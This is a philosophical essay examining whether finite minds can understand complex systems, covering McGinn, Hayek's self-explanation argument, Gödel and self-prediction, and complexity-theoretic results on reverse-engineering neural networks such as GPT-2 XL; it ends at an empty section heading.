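A mind can therefore be closed in two ways. *Representational closure* means being unable in principle to produce the true theory of something. *Psychological closure* means being unable in principle to grasp a theory intuitively, even a true one that the mind already has. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. The examples of the clock and the dog below are added for illustration.

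| Case | Can this mind produce the true theory? | Can it grasp a theory intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes, the true one | People and the pendulum clock |
| 2 | No | No | Dogs and electrons |
| 3 | No | Yes, but a false one | Philosophers who say they have explained consciousness, as McGinn sees them |
| 4 | Yes | No | People and quantum superposition, perhaps |

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks the last row. He claims that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is that every attempt to make sense of the subject bewilders people. Quantum physics is just as bewildering, since a particle in superposition can be in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find that natural. Physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave. Many theories that now seem obvious once seemed just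 as contrary to common sense, including the ideas that the earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people.

This criticism applies to part of McGinn's argument. In his 1989 paper, he invites readers to imagine any perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts that they will fail. This tests only what makes sense to people now, and quantum superposition would have failed a similar test in 1850. McGinn later goes beyond reporting bafflement and argues that the way scientists form new concepts would never lead them to the right one, which is a claim about producing the theory.

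Vlerick and Boudry also have to explain what it takes to have a theory that one cannot grasp. Someone could teach a parrot to recite Schrödinger's equation, but the parrot would not then have a theory of particles. Physicists differ from the parrot because they can use the equation to answer new questions. So although they may lack an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, they have much of the kind of grasp that a clockmaker has of a clock.

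### Whether a list of weights is a theory

Vlerick and Boudry do not discuss neural networks, but at first sight GPT-2 XL is a better example of their fourth case than quantum mechanics. The model's complete description is true in every detail, but nobody finds it intuitive. Physicists can use their equation to answer many new questions, but nobody can do that with the model's description except by running the program.

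People have so far failed to grasp the description, but the fourth case strictly requires that they could never grasp it. A more basic doubt is whether the file of weights is a theory at all.

There is a case for calling the file of a network's weights a representation of the network. Together with the code, the weights determine what the network will do with every possible input, which is more than any theory in biology achieves for an animal. The file also passes one of Vlerick and Boudry's tests, that a true representation would have been false if the thing it represents had been different. If someone changes a single weight in the running network, the file no longer describes it correctly.

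One could also compare the network with the solar system. To predict where the planets will be next year, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and a list of the planets' masses, positions and speeds. The network's code is like the laws, and its weights are like the list. Astronomers call only the laws a theory, and these are short and also apply to undiscovered planets. A network's code is short too, but the same code can produce very different networks, so everything particular to GPT-2 XL is in its weights.

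The list also falls short of Vlerick and Boudry's other requirements. They say that representing something means translating its properties into an intelligible medium, and that understanding it requires a connected web of claims that bear on the relevant facts. People can read each weight, but the file contains no claims about what any weight is for or which others it works with. The file and the code are enough to work out which word the network will choose next, but nothing in the file is about French, so it doesn't explain how the network translates a French sentence. Biologists are in a similar position with the human genome. They have its sequence of about three billion letters, but they still have to explain how a body develops from it.

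It seems better to call the weights a complete description and to reserve "theory" for an account of what the parts of the network do and how they work together. If that is right, GPT-2 XL is not an example of the fourth case, because people do not yet have the true theory. They might one day find it and grasp it, find it but fail to grasp it, or never find it.

McGinn's kind of closure would make people fail only if the theory contained an alien concept, one that matters to the machine's computation and that no explanation could make understandable to them. The file itself contains none, since it involves only simple arithmetic. The comparison with dogs suggests that the theory could contain one, but gives no particular reason to expect it. People could also fail because the shortest adequate account is too long for anyone to take in. McGinn mentions such obstacles only to set them aside,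 since he thinks neither size nor complexity stops us from explaining consciousness.

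## The argument that no mind can explain a system as complex as itself

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the complexity that McGinn set aside was the main obstacle. As a student in Vienna around 1920, he drafted a theory of how nerve impulses give rise to sensations, and he returned to it thirty years later. His book *The Sensory Order* (1952) ends with an argument that nothing can fully explain a thing as complex as itself, and that the human brain will therefore never fully explain its own workings. He expected readers to find this immediately plausible, but thought such a far-reaching claim needed a proof.

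In Hayek's theory, a nerve impulse produces the sensation of red because of its place in a network of connections, which determines what other impulses it sets off. The brain in effect sorts impulses into classes. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, counts this as an early form of connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units. He adds that Frank Rosenblatt valued Hayek's book in 1958 as a suggestion of what to investigate. Rosenblatt published his perceptron, one of the first artificial networks that learned from examples, that year.

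### Hayek's proof

For Hayek, explaining something means building a model of it in the brain from parts whose behaviour one already knows. Having such a model comes close to grasping the thing. Someone with a model of a clock, for example, can say which parts a result depends on and how the result would change if one of those parts were different.

Hayek treats model-building as a form of classifying. The brain classifies an impulse by the effects it would have in combination with different other impulses. In his schematic example, an impulse *a* produces *x* when it occurs with *o* and *p*, but *y* and *z* when it occurs with *r* and *s*. Building a model means combining several such impulses and working out what they produce together. So any limit on what a system can classify also limits what it can explain.

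He then argues that a classifier must always be more complex than the objects it classifies. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the classifier places it, ignoring all the object's other properties, and the classifier's complexity by the number of classes to which it can respond differently.

Suppose a machine sorts apples by whether they are red, whether they are ripe and whether they are bruised. Each apple has a complexity of 3, because it comes under three headings. But there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers, so a machine that treats every combination differently needs eight responses. With twenty yes-or-no headings, it needs 1,048,576. In general, m yes-or-no headings allow 2ᵐ combinations, and m headings with n possible values each allow nᵐ. A machine that grades apples from 1 to 10 for size, colour and ripeness therefore needs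 a thousand responses, although each apple still has only three grades.

Hayek's book gives the exponent for yes-or-no headings as n + 1, which seems to be a mistake, since it would produce sixteen kinds of apple instead of eight. The French edition, *L'ordre sensoriel* (2013), also has n + 1, but its formula for headings with several values gives the correct 2ᵐ when each heading has two values. The argument still holds with the corrected exponent, since 2ⁿ is also greater than n.

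Hayek's simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length. Any one object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond differently to many lengths. He also describes a calculating machine whose highest result is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways of getting that result by adding two different numbers, nearly as many ways of getting the result below it, and so on down, so the number of additions the machine can carry out is far larger than any number it can display. Likewise, a machine with a single digit cannot display a number above 9, but it can do 25 different additions of this kind, five of which give 9.

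Hayek argues that building models requires an even more complex apparatus. To predict what a particular combination of parts will do, the apparatus must be able to represent how each part would behave in a large number of other situations, so it must be more complex than any combination it can model. A more complex brain might explain ours but could not fully explain itself, and the same would be true of an even more complex brain.

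Hayek also argues that nobody could fully explain a single thought without explaining the rest of the mind, because on his theory each mental process is defined entirely by its relations to all the others. He concludes that people will always need words such as "belief" and "intention" to talk about human action, even though minds consist of physical processes. He also calls the sociology of knowledge, which tries to explain people's opinions by their material circumstances, "fundamentally misconceived".

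### What is wrong with the count

Hayek compares the number of headings for the object with the number of responses for the apparatus. These numbers measure different things, and the number of responses will always be larger because headings can be combined.

Suppose a tray holds twenty coins, each showing heads or tails, and a device has a sensor over each coin that lights a lamp if the coin shows heads. The device responds differently to each of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements, so by Hayek's measures the tray has a complexity of 20 and the device 1,048,576. But the device has only one sensor and one lamp for each coin. If we count possible states for both, the tray and the lamps have 1,048,576 each, and neither is more complex than the other.

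The calculating machine has the same problem. A machine that shows nine digits can do about 250,000,000,000,000,000 different additions of two unequal numbers. That number has eighteen digits, so the machine can't show it, but one with twice as many number wheels could.

A weaker principle still holds. An apparatus cannot distinguish more things than it has different responses. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, because if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. If we treat brains very crudely as sets of 86 billion on-off switches, they all have the same number of possible states, so the principle does not prevent one brain from having a different response to each state of another. But it would have to use every switch to do so, leaving none for working out what any of those states meant.

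The pigeonhole principle does rule out one kind of self-knowledge. Part of a brain has fewer possible states than the whole, so it cannot have a separate state for each state of the whole. This means that no part of a person's brain can hold an exact record of whatever state the whole brain is in. This is the soundest version of Hayek's conclusion, but it applies only to exact records, and people can explain many things without having an exact record of them.

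Hayek also demands more than is needed to explain one thing. He requires the explaining apparatus to be able to model every possible combination of parts, but someone trying to explain a brain has only one brain to explain. A woman can understand the lock on her front door without being able to tell apart all the locks a locksmith could make.

He can reasonably reply that a good explanation covers more than the actual case. Someone who understands the lock can say what would happen if one of its pins were longer. But she does not need to memorize an answer for each possible length, because a rule can cover them all. For small swings, the time a pendulum takes to swing is proportional to the square root of its length. Anyone who knows this one-line rule has an answer for every length, so by Hayek's measure she can give an unlimited number of responses. The number of cases therefore matters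 less than whether some short rule covers them, which is again the question of compressibility.

The phrase "as complex as itself" raises a further difficulty. Because Hayek counts only the headings that a particular apparatus uses, an object's complexity depends on what is classifying it. A person has a complexity of one to bathroom scales, which measure only weight, and a much greater complexity to a doctor. On this definition, a brain has no single degree of complexity to compare with its own powers of classification.

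In the essay *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1962), Hayek still believed that people could never exhaustively explain a mind as complex as their own, but admitted that he could not prove it rigorously. He also gave a different reason for this limit, arguing that people understand each other only because their minds follow similar rules, many of which they cannot state. He inferred that they could never communicate those rules.

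The inference is doubtful. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though most could not state the rule they are following. A grammar book can state that rule in English to readers who already follow it. Hayek could answer that reading the grammar book depends on other rules, so some will always remain unstated. That may be true at any given time, but it does not follow that any particular rule is impossible to state.

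### What Hayek thought people could still explain

Hayek thought people could still understand a mind through what he called an *explanation of the principle*, an account of how a kind of system works in general, as opposed to an explanation of the detail of one case. He meant *The Sensory Order* as an example. Marsh describes the book as offering a general scheme for explaining the mind, whatever the fine physiological detail turns out to be.

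The usual explanation of clockwork is of this kind. From it we can learn how a pair of hands can turn at constant speeds, but not exactly how fast a particular clock will run before anyone has built it, or where its hands will be at a given moment. Likewise, scientists may fully understand how waves form and travel on water, but Hayek thought they would probably never predict the shape of a wave at a particular place and time on the ocean.

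Hayek held that explaining the principle and explaining the detail differ in degree, and that strictly speaking every explanation is an explanation of the principle, since it covers only what a class of events has in common. A more complicated model explains more about each case but applies to fewer cases. People can usually add detail to a model, but in meteorology and biology they often cannot, because there are more variables than a human mind can find out or handle. Hayek called this a practical limit, which people may hope to keep pushing back, and distinguished it from the absolute limit that he thought he had proved.

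Hayek's readers have mostly been interested in the political implications of this argument. Cheung's *Beyond Complexity* (2011) describes the common view that Hayek's account of the mind strengthens his case against "constructivist rationalism", roughly the belief that people can deliberately design a society's institutions. If we can give only explanations of the principle for complex things, a planner cannot expect to understand an economy in detail.

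This concession greatly limits what the argument shows about finite minds. If explanations differ only in degree, they range from a remark that is true of all clocks to a prediction of where one clock's hands will be at noon next Tuesday. Much of what people want from an explanation lies between the two. A woman who knows that her clock will lose time in a hot summer understands something important about it, even if she cannot say how many seconds it will lose. Hayek's absolute limit, if it exists, applies only to the most detailed explanations.

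He also conceded, more surprisingly, that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that fully reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He saw no contradiction in this, because people already build calculating machines that solve problems nobody has solved before, knowing in advance only that the results will accord with the principles built into the machine.

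On Hayek's view, the limit applies to what a brain can explain unaided, and people can build things they could not explain in detail, as they did with GPT-2 XL. Hayek put quotation marks around "explaining" when he applied the word to his imaginary machine. He did not discuss whether the machine's owner would understand a brain any better, which depends on what people can learn from machines that contain more knowledge than they have.

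### Predicting and describing oneself

Besides the counting argument, Hayek gave one that does not depend on size. He said that to explain her own knowledge at a given moment, a person would have to act on that knowledge and at the same time have additional knowledge of what determines it. Feser (2013), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, describes the regress this could lead to. When a person reflects on one group of mental operations, she uses others, and to understand those she needs still others, without end. Hayek therefore called the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction".

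Feser mainly discusses a dispute between Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper. In letters about *The Sensory Order*, Popper told Hayek that no theory of physical causes could account for people's ability to describe things and argue about them. In a reply he never finished, Hayek argued that if the mind were a system of physical causes, it would be unable to explain itself fully, so we should expect the difficulties we have in explaining it. Feser objects that this misses Popper's point. Popper wanted to know how a physical system could refer to anything at all, and puzzles about self-reference arise only once a system can refer to something. This is a good objection to Hayek's use of this limit on self-explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the limit exists.

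Hayek also mentioned the logician Kurt Gödel several times when making this argument. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list them, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020) reports that Hayek saw the mind's inability to explain itself as a more general case of this theorem. Van Den Hauwe's *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism* (2011) argues that the connection is only an analogy or a metaphor.

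Van Den Hauwe's reading seems right. Gödel's theorem does resemble Hayek's argument, because a stronger set of axioms can prove a statement that a weaker set leaves open, but leaves other statements open itself, much as Hayek's superior brain could explain ours but not itself. But the theorem is about what can be proved, and a person may be able to explain how a system works without being able to prove every truth about numbers. Gödel's method even gives some reason to doubt Hayek's conclusion. Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof", which he could do only because arithmetic can express a full description of its own rules of proof.

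Popper himself argued in 1950 that even in a world governed entirely by Newton's laws, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. A box with a red lamp and a green lamp shows why. The box predicts which lamp it will light, then lights the other one. Its prediction would be wrong however powerful the computer inside it was. Yet a child who has watched the box once can read its prediction and say correctly which lamp will come on.

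The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied similar reasoning to people in 1960. Suppose a scientist writes down a complete prediction of what a woman will choose, based on the present state of her brain. If she reads it and believes it, her brain is no longer in that state, and the prediction may fail. The scientist could allow for this by writing a prediction that will come true if she believes it. But it is guaranteed only if she believes it, so she would not necessarily be mistaken to reject it. The scientist can avoid this problem by not showing her the prediction.

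David Wolpert has proved a much more general result. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knows the position and speed of every particle and can therefore compute the whole future. Wolpert showed that no demon can do this if it is part of the universe it predicts. According to Scientific American, the proof assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and holds however much computing power the demon has. It also covers observations of the present and records of the past.

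Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, find a related limit that also comes from the observer's position. Observers inside a system that never stops producing new things, such as an economy, can form only local theories, which depend on their own point of view.

None of these results prevents a system from containing a complete description of itself. It may seem that it would have to, because the description would need to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. But consider this instruction:

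*Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

An instruction can be written so that anyone who obeys it will write out the instruction itself, word for word. It uses the same phrase in two ways, once as an order to follow and once as text to copy. Programmers use this method to write programs that print their own code. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem which implies that a program can obtain its own full description and then compute with it, for example by counting its own instructions or simulating its own first thousand steps. A living cell similarly uses its DNA as instructions for building proteins and also copies it for a daughter cell.

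A finite system can therefore contain a full description of itself without contradiction, as long as this means a description of its rules and starting state. But the program generally cannot use this description to predict its own behavior in advance, because simulating a thousand steps normally takes it more than a thousand steps. By the pigeonhole argument, it also cannot keep a separate copy of every detail of its memory as the memory changes.

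### What applies to someone studying a network

The limits on self-prediction arise because the predictor is part of what it is predicting, or because its prediction affects the outcome. A researcher studying a trained network is in neither position. She can copy GPT-2 XL, run the copy on any input and write down the result without changing the original. If she types her prediction into the original, that is a new input, and she can run the copy on it to find out how the original will respond. The limits do apply to predicting how the whole field of artificial intelligence will develop, because researchers are part of that system and their predictions affect it.

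By Hayek's own standard, GPT-2 XL should be small enough for people to explain. Its 1.5 billion weights, at 16 bits each, amount to 24 billion yes-or-no headings, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. A model with a trillion weights has 16 trillion headings, far more than the brain's neurons but fewer than the roughly hundred trillion connections between them. These comparisons are crude. A neuron is much more than a switch, but that makes the brain more complex and so strengthens the point.

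However, a person cannot use her whole brain to store a network, because she would first have to read the weights, and reading all the weights of the trillion-weight model would take thousands of years. The text she can read in a lifetime has far fewer possible states than the weights do, so by the pigeonhole principle, no unaided person could know the exact weights of such a model unless those weights had a much shorter description.

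Hayek's distinction between practical and absolute limits is useful here, even though his proof of the absolute limit fails. He regarded the weather as a practical obstacle because it has too many variables for a human mind to handle. Large networks seem to belong in the same group, though their variables are all known. To show that they are more than a practical obstacle, someone would have to prove that no account short enough for a person to learn could explain what they do.

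## The case that large learned models are too complex to explain

Locke, McGinn and Hayek asked what the mind could understand, but as computers spread, philosophers began to ask whether a given person could follow a particular process. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every relevant step in it. Relevant steps are roughly those that bear on whether she should accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

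Ordinary opacity can be temporary, as when an accountant explains a baffling tax bill to a client. It also depends on the person, because one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers trivial. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. People must then judge methods that go beyond their own abilities, a situation he calls the "anthropocentric predicament." He cites Locke's *Essay* as an example of an older philosophy that dealt only with human knowledge.

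Humphreys's reasons, speed and complexity, show that people cannot follow the steps in practice, but his definition of essential opacity requires that they never could. Opacity also depends on which steps are relevant. Someone who adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time has to get 999,999 additions right, but the separate additions no longer matter to someone who knows that the sum is n(n + 1)/2 and can work out 500,000,500,000 in one line. Humphreys similarly says that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a direct solution to the equations that a computer now has to work through step by step. So to show that a large network is essentially opaque, someone would have to show either that it has no such shortcut or that nobody could find the one it has.

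### Board games and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that there may be no short explanation of a large learned model. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to teach Go through instruction books, and have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think that good play in Go depends on a very large number of rules, and that however many of the best ones a player learns, the remaining rules still matter a great deal.

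They also point to the number of possible games. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. A piece of advice that ruled out half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so a player would need more than 5,000 such pieces to get down to a single game.

These numbers are weak evidence that Go has no short winning strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heaps can be any size, so there is no limit to the number of possible games. Yet one rule wins from every winnable position, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in each column. The failure of so many people to find a short strategy for Go is better evidence, though it is not proof.

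Their other argument is about how much information a capable network must contain. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work out any of these facts from the others, so no description of them can be much shorter than a list. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object in this way, and they seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Lillicrap and Kording infer that a network with the same range of abilities must contain a similar amount of detail, and that any much smaller version will perform badly.

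This is plausible, but it shows less about understanding than they suggest. Facts about balloons may be incompressible, but they are not hard to understand, and people with finite minds know them. A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel. Someone who wants to know how a network answers questions about balloons needs to know how it stores and retrieves facts, not every fact it has stored. Similarly, a person can understand how a library works without reading the books. Hayek would have called such an account an explanation of the principle.

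Lillicrap and Kording could answer that a library keeps its catalogue apart from its books, while a network spreads what it has learned across the same weights it computes with. The argument about balloons does not settle whether people can separate what a real network has learned from how it computes. That requires examining real networks.

Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain as physicists describe a gas, by properties such as temperature and pressure, without following single atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a description exists. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a network are not interchangeable either. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model might predict something simple, such as eye movements, but deny that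 a compact model could perform the brain's harder tasks. They may well be right, but a model does not have to perform those tasks to explain how the brain does.

### Why incompressibility does not settle the question

Some readers may want to support this with the earlier counting argument, which shows that no program can shorten most strings by much. If a network's weights were random digits, there would almost certainly be no shorter way to write them down.

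But training picks weights that reduce errors, not random ones, and researchers have often managed to shrink the resulting network. AlexNet, which made neural networks famous in 2012 by recognising objects in photographs, has about 60 million weights. According to Lillicrap and Kording, networks for the same task do not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could read that many in about 28 hours at one number a second, but Lillicrap and Kording say that people still cannot understand the shrunken networks in any meaningful sense. They add that even networks that recognise handwritten digits are hard to put in a readable form.

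Some networks even have a very short exact description. The training code, the training data and the random seed (the number used to generate the starting weights) together determine the final weights, if the computer does its arithmetic in the same order each time. For GPT-2 XL, this description is far longer than the weights themselves, because it includes 40 gigabytes of training text. But AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely from games against itself, so the rules of Go, a few thousand lines of code and a seed are enough to determine its millions of weights. AlphaGo Zero is therefore simple when measured by description length, but nobody can use that description to explain why it prefers one move to another.

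Perfect play in Go has a short description too. A program about a page long could follow every possible continuation to the end and choose a move that wins against every reply, but no computer that people could build would ever finish running it. The facts about balloons have no short description, yet people can take them in, whereas the short description of perfect Go takes far too many steps to use. People lack an account of perfect Go that is both short and quick to use, and the counting argument does not show whether one exists.

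Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand how networks learn much better than what networks have learned. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules by which a brain grows and learns may be simple enough to write down even if its contents are not.

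They leave open whether people could ever understand a trained network, but suggest that if it is impossible, researchers might look for a way to prove it.

### Looking for the parts that matter

Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of which problems take too long to solve, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) applied it to neural networks in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They studied a basic task in mechanistic interpretability, finding the circuit responsible for a piece of behaviour. They define a circuit as any set of neurons and the connections between them, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when run alone. The whole network is always sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits, which should be easier to understand.

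The obvious method is to try every set of neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about two seconds for a network of 31 neurons and about 150,000 years for one of 72. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so the number of sets has more than 92,000 digits.

A cleverer method might avoid most of this work. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Problems that have a fast method make up the class P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can at least check a proposed solution, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and if so, no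 NP-hard problem has a fast method.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small circuits is NP-hard by turning a familiar puzzle into a network. In one example of the puzzle, ten guests are at a party, 20 pairs of them know each other, and the task is to decide whether some four guests all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more, which makes 32. They choose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons exactly when four such guests exist. Those 12 are the neurons for the four guests, the six pairs among them and the extra two. A fast way of finding small circuits would therefore also solve the party puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have long known that the puzzle is NP-hard when the party and the group can be any size.

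The networks in these proofs have the simplest common design, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Language models such as GPT-2 contain blocks of the same design. A longer study, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), classifies many more questions about these networks. Its main results for sufficient circuits are as follows.

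| Question about a network | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on one particular input? | NP-complete | NP-hard, but a fast method can check a proposed circuit |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Believed to be harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit can take too long |
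| Either question, for a network with few layers and a small circuit | W[1]-hard | The cost does not come only from the number of layers or the size of the circuit |
| Which circuit works on one input and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without? | P | A fast method exists |

The second question is so hard because someone has to propose a circuit and then compare it with the network on every possible input, just as finding a winning chess move requires checking a candidate against every reply. For a picture of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, a number with 237 digits. An explanation that covers only the inputs people have tried may fail on the next one. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why researchers have found circuits that seemed faithful in tests but did not match the network on other inputs.

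The W[1] result suggests that the search can be unmanageable even if the circuit is small. Trying every set of ten neurons would find a circuit of ten, but GPT-2 XL has about 2 × 10⁴⁸ such sets. If another widely held conjecture is true, no method can confine the steep growth in running time to the size of the circuit, the number of layers, or several other features that engineers might keep small.

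Settling for an approximate answer does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods of five kinds:

- a method whose circuit is never more than some fixed number of neurons too large
- a family of methods that can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, given more time
- a method that is right in all but a small number of cases
- a method that is right with high probability
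- a method that is always right and very probably fast

These results, too, depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Ruling out every chosen percentage also does not by itself rule out a fast method whose circuits are never more than, say, twice the smallest size, which might be good enough for a researcher.

The problem in the last row of the table is easier. Suppose a researcher lines up all the neurons and switches them off from one end. The circuit works with none off and fails with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron makes it fail. She can find such a neuron by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch, which takes at most 19 tests for GPT-2 XL. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues believe that popular automated methods, which test parts one at a time and remove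 those that hardly affect the output, mostly solve this easier problem.

Unlike McGinn's limit, the one these results describe would also apply to a mind with better concepts. A faster computer would help only with slightly larger networks, since each added neuron can double the work. Lillicrap and Kording had wondered whether superhuman machines might understand networks that people cannot. If understanding a network requires finding its smallest circuit, those machines would face the same limit.

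But understanding probably does not require finding the smallest circuit. A mechanic can understand an engine without proving that no engine with fewer parts would run. And a researcher who found the smallest circuit would know which neurons were enough to produce the behavior, but would still have to work out what those neurons were doing.

### Questions that no program can answer

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, reached a more drastic result with a different test of understanding. They had in mind doctors who treat addiction or depression with brain implants and want to disturb as few places as possible. By their definition, someone has reverse-engineered a system if she can produce a compact summary of it that gives the smallest set of changes needed to make it behave in some desired way.

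A proof based on Rice's theorem shows that no program can reverse-engineer every system of a certain broad class. According to the theorem, no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a universal reverse-engineering program existed. Anyone could use it to find how many changes a given program needed in order to have the property. If the program needed none, it already had the property, so this would be a general method of the kind Rice's theorem rules out.

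The proof applies only to systems whose parts can take infinitely many values. Gurushankar and Grover say that the problem is decidable if the number of values is finite. GPT-2 XL stores each number in a fixed number of bits and reads a limited stretch of text, so a method exists for it, but could take longer than the age of the universe. Gurushankar and Grover also see no natural reason to look for the fewest possible changes in an artificial network, since nobody has to operate on it.

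Their own examples show how much a system's structure matters. In one, a message crosses a square grid of units along the diagonal, and the task is to redirect it to some other unit. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million units, but a very short program can specify which ones to change, because the same simple rule works everywhere. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but it doesn't rule out a method for an easy system like this one.

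### Whether trained networks are the hard cases

The same reply applies to the results on circuits. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its cases are hard, and Adolfi and colleagues built their hard cases by hand from puzzles about parties. The networks people want to understand come from training, and they might be much easier cases.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard can be a poor forecast of what is possible in practice. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network is itself NP-hard, even when the network has only three neurons. Their problem was to decide whether any choice of weights would fit a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers can now train networks with more than a trillion weights because they accept weights that are good enough, and because real data are not the worst case.

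Adolfi and colleagues know this objection and say that their results should not paralyse the field. They note that the single-input version of the problem can be translated into a standard logic puzzle that has very good solvers. They accept that trained networks could have a helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that are not faithful. That evidence is weak, since methods can also disagree because they are crude or because their designers were looking for different things. The result about methods that fail in only a few cases does show that there are more than a handful of hard networks, but nobody has shown that training tends to produce them.

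The difficulty of explaining a model can also depend on the exact question. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, studied explanations that list enough features of an input to make a model's decision likely. They proved that there is a fast method for finding a list that works on average over a fixed set of data and from which no features can be dropped. The same task for a single case is NP-hard, though one might expect it to be easier.

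In a single case, knowing more can make a decision look less likely. Suppose a model has said that a skua, an Antarctic seabird, can fly. "It is a bird" supports that answer well. "It is a bird and lives in Antarctica" supports it less well, because penguins also live there and cannot fly. But when support is averaged over all the animals, an extra fact never weakens it, so a program can go through the facts once, dropping each one it can do without, and never has to recheck them.

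Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use similar reasoning to find circuits in trained networks and prove that they are faithful. They give the network and a candidate circuit the same picture. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other, both for that picture and for every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount at each pixel. This covers infinitely many pictures, which testing could not do. If the proof succeeds, they remove another part from the circuit and try again.

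They did this for four image networks. The one that recognizes handwritten digits has 31 neurons and 10,479 weights. The other three have 8, 48 and 72 filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network applies across an image. Each circuit covered three pictures of the same kind and the pictures very close to them.

For the network with 72 filters, the usual method of testing on samples found circuits in less than a second. These had about 16 filters on average, but only 46.5% of them stayed faithful on all the nearby pictures. The circuits with proofs had about 19 filters and were all faithful, but each took about 50 minutes to find. For the digit network, only 19.2% of the circuits from ordinary testing stayed faithful. A circuit can evidently pass its tests and still be wrong about pictures that a person could hardly tell from the tested ones.

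Hadad and colleagues also addressed a weakness of removing parts one at a time. Suppose an output is a − b + c, and all three parts always have the same value. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the method keeps all three, even though a and b cancel and c alone would be enough. They found conditions under which this cannot happen, and a way to calculate a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit they had found was exactly that size, so no smaller one could be faithful. Finding the smallest faithful circuit is NP-hard in general, but in those runs they had done it for a small trained network, one picture at a time.

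This supports the view that trained networks can be easier than the worst case, but the networks tested are tiny. GPT-2 XL has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the digit network, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

One of their results also discourages hope for short explanations. When they allowed each dot of a digit to vary by five times as much, the average circuit grew from about 16 of the network's 31 neurons to about 29. Some of that growth may have occurred because the verifier has a time limit and cannot always finish proving that a neuron is safe to remove. But a circuit of 29 neurons is almost the whole network, so identifying it explains very little.

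## The case that people can understand any system, given time and tools

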